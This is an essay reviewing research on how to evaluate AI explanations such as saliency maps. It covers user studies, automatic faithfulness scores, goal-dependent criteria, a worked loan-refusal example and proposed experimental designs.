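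People can also resist an explanation because they already have an opinion about the answer. *My, my, how can I resist you?*, by Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, tested "bogus" explanations, which sound plausible but do not reflect the AI's reasoning. Participants decided whether a song had won or lost the Eurovision Song Contest. Those who got bogus explanations were less likely to follow the AI than those who got none, and people generally relied on their own intuition. This is evidence that a plausible false explanation won't always persuade people, at least when they feel able to judge for themselves.

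Participants in the heatmap experiment had no such intuition to rely on. The shifted heatmaps looked like the correct ones, and the AI's answers during practice were the only sign that something was wrong. Afterwards, 59 per cent of people with fully correct heatmaps agreed that they understood how the AI worked. So did 40 per cent of those whose heatmaps were 70 per cent correct and 37 per cent of those whose heatmaps were 55 per cent correct, although both groups had predicted little better than chance.

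Ratings were also a poor guide to which individuals had understood. With fully correct heatmaps, people who rated the explanations higher tended to predict somewhat better, with correlations between 0.28 and 0.43 for the five questions. In the other groups, most of the correlations were close to zero. Even with fully correct heatmaps, the relationship appeared only among people who predicted at least 80 per cent correctly, though the two subgroups had only 23 and 28 people. Designers may therefore learn least about understanding from a satisfaction survey when the explanations are faulty, which is when they most need the information.

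Ratings can also miss the benefit of a better explanation. In the Social Security experiment, satisfaction with the practice section did not differ significantly between the groups ($p = .099$), even though those with informative explanations had made smaller errors. Anik and Bunt's participants, however, noticed when information was missing, and the summaries sometimes left them uncertain or doubtful. It is much easier to see that a summary is short than to notice that one important factor is missing from an explanation that looks thorough.

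These results suggest that obvious and hidden defects cause different problems. A person who notices that an explanation is false may distrust good advice from the system, but can at least ignore the explanation. Someone who doesn't notice may keep trusting the system and learn something untrue. This would fit the finding that incorrect explanations of birds did more harm to non-experts, who were presumably less able to recognise a false description.

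It is still an interpretation drawn from experiments that differ in many other ways. To test it directly, researchers could give all participants the same false explanations and teach only half of them enough about the subject to recognise the errors. They would need to measure trust and performance separately, because the trained group might trust the system less and still make better decisions.

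## Do scores obtained without people predict whether an explanation helps?

Researchers have also scored the output of existing explanation methods by computer and checked whether the methods with better scores helped people more. Those methods mostly did not, but these studies are weaker evidence against the scores than they look.

### Three comparisons using pictures

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, asked 320 people to decide whether an image classifier had labelled pictures correctly. Everyone saw the label and the classifier's confidence in it. Some also saw a heatmap from GradCAM or from a method that searches for the part of the picture that most supports the label. Others also saw three similar training pictures with the same label, or a heatmap from a program that finds the most conspicuous object without using the classifier.

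On photographs from ImageNet, people were right 72.4 per cent of the time with no explanation, 72.6 with GradCAM, 72.1 with the heatmap that ignored the classifier and 76.1 with the similar pictures. GradCAM did not do significantly better than the heatmap that ignored the classifier, which serves as a control because it can't reflect the classifier's reasons.

The automatic scores in this study measured how well each heatmap matched a box that people had drawn around the object. For GradCAM on ImageNet, the scores' correlations with people's accuracy ranged from 0.15 to 0.22. For the other method, and for both methods on a harder set of dog breeds, they ranged from −0.12 to 0.07. Like the ERASER benchmark, these scores measure agreement with people, so the correlations provide little evidence about correctness.

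*What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* did test scores meant to measure correctness. In each of its three tasks, about 240 people studied 15 pictures in three rounds, together with a classifier's outputs and, in most groups, saliency maps. After each round they predicted the outputs for seven new pictures without any maps. The measure of usefulness was

$$\text{utility} = \frac{\text{accuracy after training with maps}}{\text{accuracy after training without maps}}$$

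One classifier told huskies from wolves by the background. For that classifier, GradCAM had a utility of 1.34 and plain gradients had 1.06. For a classifier that told apart leaves from two plant families, plain gradients tied for the best utility at 1.13 and GradCAM had 1.10. The researchers suspect that GradCAM's coarse maps suit a classifier that relies on large areas such as snow, and that plain gradients suit one that relies on leaf veins and edges. No method helped when the task was to tell kit foxes from red foxes.

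Deletion, insertion and another measure of faithfulness all predicted utility poorly. If anything, methods with better deletion scores tended to be less useful, since some of the least useful methods had some of the best scores.

A different computed score, which measures how similar the highlighted regions look in the two classes, predicted utility better. Based on the published figures, its correlation with utility is about −0.75 across the 18 combinations of method and task. If the highlighted parts of both foxes look much the same, a map shows people where to look but not how to tell the foxes apart. So a computer may be able to predict when saliency maps won't help people, though the evidence comes from only three tasks and the score doesn't measure whether a map accurately shows what the model relied on.

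In *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?*, Kares, Speith and colleagues (2025) collected ratings, performance and automatic scores in one experiment. Each of the 166 participants, nearly all graduates in information technology, saw maps from one of three methods for 12 kinds of object. For each kind, participants estimated the percentage of pictures the classifier got right and predicted which of six further pictures it would get right.

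| | GradCAM | Guided BackProp | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error in the estimate, in points | 18.1 | 20.3 | 21.3 |
| Wrong predictions about single pictures | 37% | 39% | 40% |
| Satisfaction, from 1 to 5 | 3.98 | 3.91 | 3.87 |
| Deletion (lower is better) | 0.127 | 0.069 | 0.128 |
| Insertion (higher is better) | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| Share of the map inside the object's box (higher is better) | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.41 |

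People's estimates were most accurate with GradCAM, but Guided BackProp had the best results on four of the seven automatic scores. Trust and satisfaction did not differ significantly between the groups.

Kares and colleagues also tested whether, within each method, maps with better scores were associated with better estimates. Of the 21 combinations of score and method, 12 gave a significant result, but in 7 of them better scores were associated with worse estimates. Only deletion and the share of the map inside the box never had a significant association in the wrong direction. I would not rely on any of the 12 significant results.

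Each score took only 12 values per method, one for each kind of object. The analysis allowed for differences between participants but not between objects, so if people happened to misjudge one kind of object badly, any score that was unusual for that object would seem to predict their errors.

*Quality Metrics for Transparent Machine Learning With and Without Humans* (2021) concludes from experiments on perception that automatic scores don't represent what matters to people. It also matters whether the scores are compared with users' ratings or with their performance. *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024), a review of research on saliency maps, notes that users can rate one method above another yet perform worse with it.

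### Why the weak correlations are hard to read

Explanation methods differ in more than correctness. GradCAM's maps show a few smooth patches, while Guided BackProp's look like pencil sketches. Kares and colleagues followed common practice and laid GradCAM's maps over a clearly visible picture, LIME's over a faint one and Guided BackProp's over none. They put the original picture above every map to compensate, but GradCAM may still have done best partly because its maps were easier to match to the picture. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* objects that such differences could have affected the results of all three studies, and adds that the methods' scores often differed only slightly. In its own controlled test, people's accuracy clearly fell only when correctness dropped by 30 percentage points.

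People can also judge many of an AI system's labels correctly without an explanation. When Nguyen and colleagues weighted their results to match the usual mix of ImageNet pictures, people who saw only the label and the confidence score were right about 85 per cent of the time. The best heatmap raised this to about 89 per cent, which leaves little room to detect the benefit of a better one. Many people judged the label correctly even when the heatmap missed the object.

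Small samples weaken correlations as well. Only about two people judged each combination of picture and explanation in that study, so a picture's accuracy was usually 0, 50 or 100 per cent. Random error of this kind shrinks a correlation roughly as follows:

$$r_{\text{observed}} \approx r_{\text{true}} \times \sqrt{\text{reliability}}$$

Reliability here is the share of variation between pictures that reflects real differences rather than chance. If it were 0.25, a true correlation of 0.44 would appear as 0.22. Comparing whole methods avoids this problem but leaves few data points. With six methods, a correlation must exceed about 0.81 to be statistically significant.

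The scores may also be poor measures of correctness. Guided BackProp had the best deletion score in the experiment by Kares and colleagues, yet it produced much the same map after Adebayo and colleagues randomised every weight in a network. Later work disputed that test, but the contrast is reason to doubt both the score and the method. A weak correlation between deletion scores and human performance could mean that correctness doesn't help people, or that deletion scores don't measure correctness well.

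### Does a good explanation depend on its purpose?

*Goal-based Explanation Evaluation* (Leake, 1991) argued that no standard for judging explanations can work if it ignores why someone wants one. Suppose bad management and high taxes would each have been enough to bankrupt a company. A local politician who wants to prevent more bankruptcies can use the explanation about taxes, because the government can lower taxes but can't replace managers. A shareholder in a low-tax state learns more from the explanation about management.

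Both explanations are true, so we can't choose between them by testing for truth. Demanding every cause doesn't help either, because the list would have no natural end. Anyone who explains a bankruptcy has to select a few causes with some purpose in mind.

This is a convincing argument against criteria that ignore goals, but not against evaluation without participants. Leake's computer program ACCEPTER judged explanations of surprising news stories by checking whether they contained the information that a particular goal required. More recently, *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (2025), by Elisha, Cohen and colleagues, proposes measures of faithfulness for particular questions, such as why a classifier chose "sports car" and not "convertible". A map that highlights the wheels might explain why the classifier identified a car, but it wouldn't answer that question. In *Saliency Cards* (2022), Boggust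 also objects to evaluations that assume everyone wants the same qualities, and proposes documenting ten attributes of each method so that users can choose for themselves.

The case for objective measures is partly practical. Kares and colleagues note that a computer can score explanations of many models on large datasets, while user studies are expensive and people may prefer an explanation that is easy to use over one that improves their performance. A stronger reason is that whether an explanation is true of a model doesn't depend on what anyone wants from it. In one of Leake's own examples, taken from a film, a used car stalls during a test drive, and the salesman tells the buyer that the car just hates expensive petrol. The explanation is false, but it serves the salesman's goal better than the truth would. A bank could have a similar motive for blaming a refusal on the applicant's debts,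 whether or not the debts affected the model's decision.

These positions are compatible if correctness is necessary but not sufficient. Stumpf, Teso and Daly, in *Explainability in Focus*, their report on a 2025 seminar at the German computer science centre Dagstuhl, recommend checking that an explanation is technically sound before testing it on users. A weak correlation would not refute this view. Suppose that a false explanation never helps and a true one helps a fifth of the time:

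| | Helps | Doesn't help |
|---|---|---|
| True explanation | 18 | 72 |
| False explanation | 0 | 10 |

The correlation between truth and helpfulness is

$$\frac{18 \times 10 - 72 \times 0}{\sqrt{90 \times 10 \times 18 \times 82}} \approx 0.16$$

even though no explanation in the table helps without being true. The correlation is low because most of the explanations are true and most of the true ones fail for some other reason.

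Correctness isn't necessary for every purpose, though. At the same seminar, Peter Clark described an explanation as an argument that a conclusion is valid, which need not reflect how the model reached it. Such an argument may be enough for someone checking an answer to a science question, but not for an applicant who wants to know whether the bank used their address. Nguyen and colleagues asked people whether a label fitted a picture, which is mainly a question about the picture. It is therefore less surprising that a heatmap unrelated to the classifier served them as well as GradCAM did.

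### How the importance of each criterion varies

Liao and colleagues surveyed 35 experts in explainable AI and 32 people with experience of financial investment. Both groups rated how important 12 criteria would be for different uses of explanations, on a scale from 1 to 5. The experts considered one of five applications, including loan evaluation, and the application made no significant difference to their ratings. The use did. These are some of the experts' averages:

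| Criterion | Improving a model | Supporting a decision | Auditing a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness (correctness) | 4.61 | 4.14 | 4.54 |
| Completeness | 3.67 | 3.11 | 4.37 |
| Communicating uncertainty | 4.24 | 4.26 | 4.00 |
| Ease of understanding | 3.94 | 3.97 | 3.49 |
| Helping the user act | 3.48 | 3.91 | 3.06 |

Across the six uses in the survey, the experts' average rating ranged from 4.09 to 4.61 for faithfulness and from 3.11 to 4.37 for completeness. One expert explained that completeness matters for understanding a whole system, which someone making a single decision usually doesn't need to do. Another would give up some detail for people new to a system.

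The experts and the investors mostly agreed, but the investors cared more about explanations tailored to their own needs. For assessing what a system can do, the investors rated tailoring 4.28 on average, while the experts rated it 3.63. A designer who asked only experts would probably underrate tailoring.

The ratings are opinions about imagined situations, and people may be wrong about what would help them. Liao and colleagues also left out people who want to contest a decision, so the surveys can't show what a rejected applicant would consider important.

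### One loan refusal, three readers

Suppose a bank's model starts from a 30 per cent probability of refusal, and the bank refuses anyone above 60 per cent. One applicant reaches 90 per cent and receives this explanation: "Your missed payments added 40 percentage points to your probability of refusal, your debts added 15 and your low income added 5." The bank has rerun the model and confirmed that each factor adds exactly this much, whatever the others are.

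The applicant wants to know how to get a loan. Paying off the debts would lower the probability to 75 per cent, and earning more as well would lower it to 70, but the bank would still refuse. Once the missed payments drop off the applicant's record, the probability will fall to 50 and the bank will approve the loan. The explanation doesn't give the cut-off or the date when the payments stop counting. An applicant who relied on it and spent their savings on the debts would still be refused, even though the explanation is true.

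An auditor wants to know whether the model treats some neighbourhoods worse than others. The three factors account for the whole rise from 30 to 90 per cent, which suggests that the address made no difference for this applicant, but the auditor needs the same information about many others. The explanation is enough for a developer who only wants to check how the model arrived at 90 per cent.

| Question | Applicant | Auditor | Developer |
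|---|---|---|---|
| Are the figures true of the model? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Do they add up to the whole rise? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Does the explanation contain what this reader needs? | No | No | Yes |
| Can this reader act on it? | Not safely | Not yet | Yes |
| Is it easy to follow? | Perhaps not | Probably | Yes |

Everyone would also judge reversibility the same way, since an undo button either restores the model or doesn't. Normally only the developer would care about it. Incrementalism could matter to the applicant too if the bank had recorded the missed payments by mistake, because the applicant would want to see the probability fall from 90 to 50 per cent after correcting the record.

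The bank can fix some of what the applicant finds missing without participants. It can require every refusal letter to name a change that would lead to approval, and a program can test each suggestion on the model. But a program can't measure whether applicants understand "added 40 percentage points", or whether they would still pay off their debts first.

### Designs that other researchers can reuse

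The Dagstuhl participants wanted to make such evaluations easier to compare. One of them, Timo Speith, had found nearly 250 proposed properties for evaluating explainable AI in 160 publications. Stumpf and colleagues describe three experiments that other researchers could adapt, each for a different use.

To test whether explanations help people improve a model, the researchers would ask medical experts to correct a tumour classifier's output on 20 images, about three of which it had got wrong. Only some of the experts would see explanations. The researchers would then retrain the classifier on the corrections and measure whether it had improved.

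To test whether an explanation helps people make a decision, researchers would ask nurses to choose which patient should get the only free intensive care bed, first on their own and then with advice from an AI that is right 80 per cent of the time. One group would get only the advice, and two other groups would also get an explanation, each of a different kind. The researchers would count how often nurses followed good advice, rejected good advice and followed bad advice.

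The design for assessing fairness uses a system that screens job applicants. The design distinguishes between applicants, hiring managers, job centre staff and watchdogs such as a union or a company's ethics department. Counterfactual explanations would suit applicants, who want to know what to change, while feature attributions would help managers and watchdogs see whether the system relies on a protected characteristic such as ethnicity. A computer would measure how faithful and stable the explanations are and how many cases they cover, and people would provide evidence on understanding, trust and perceived fairness. Members of the public could play the applicants, but hiring managers would be harder to imitate, according to the report.

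None of the three designs includes a group that gets deliberately worse explanations, but researchers could add one to the intensive care experiment by swapping explanations between cases.
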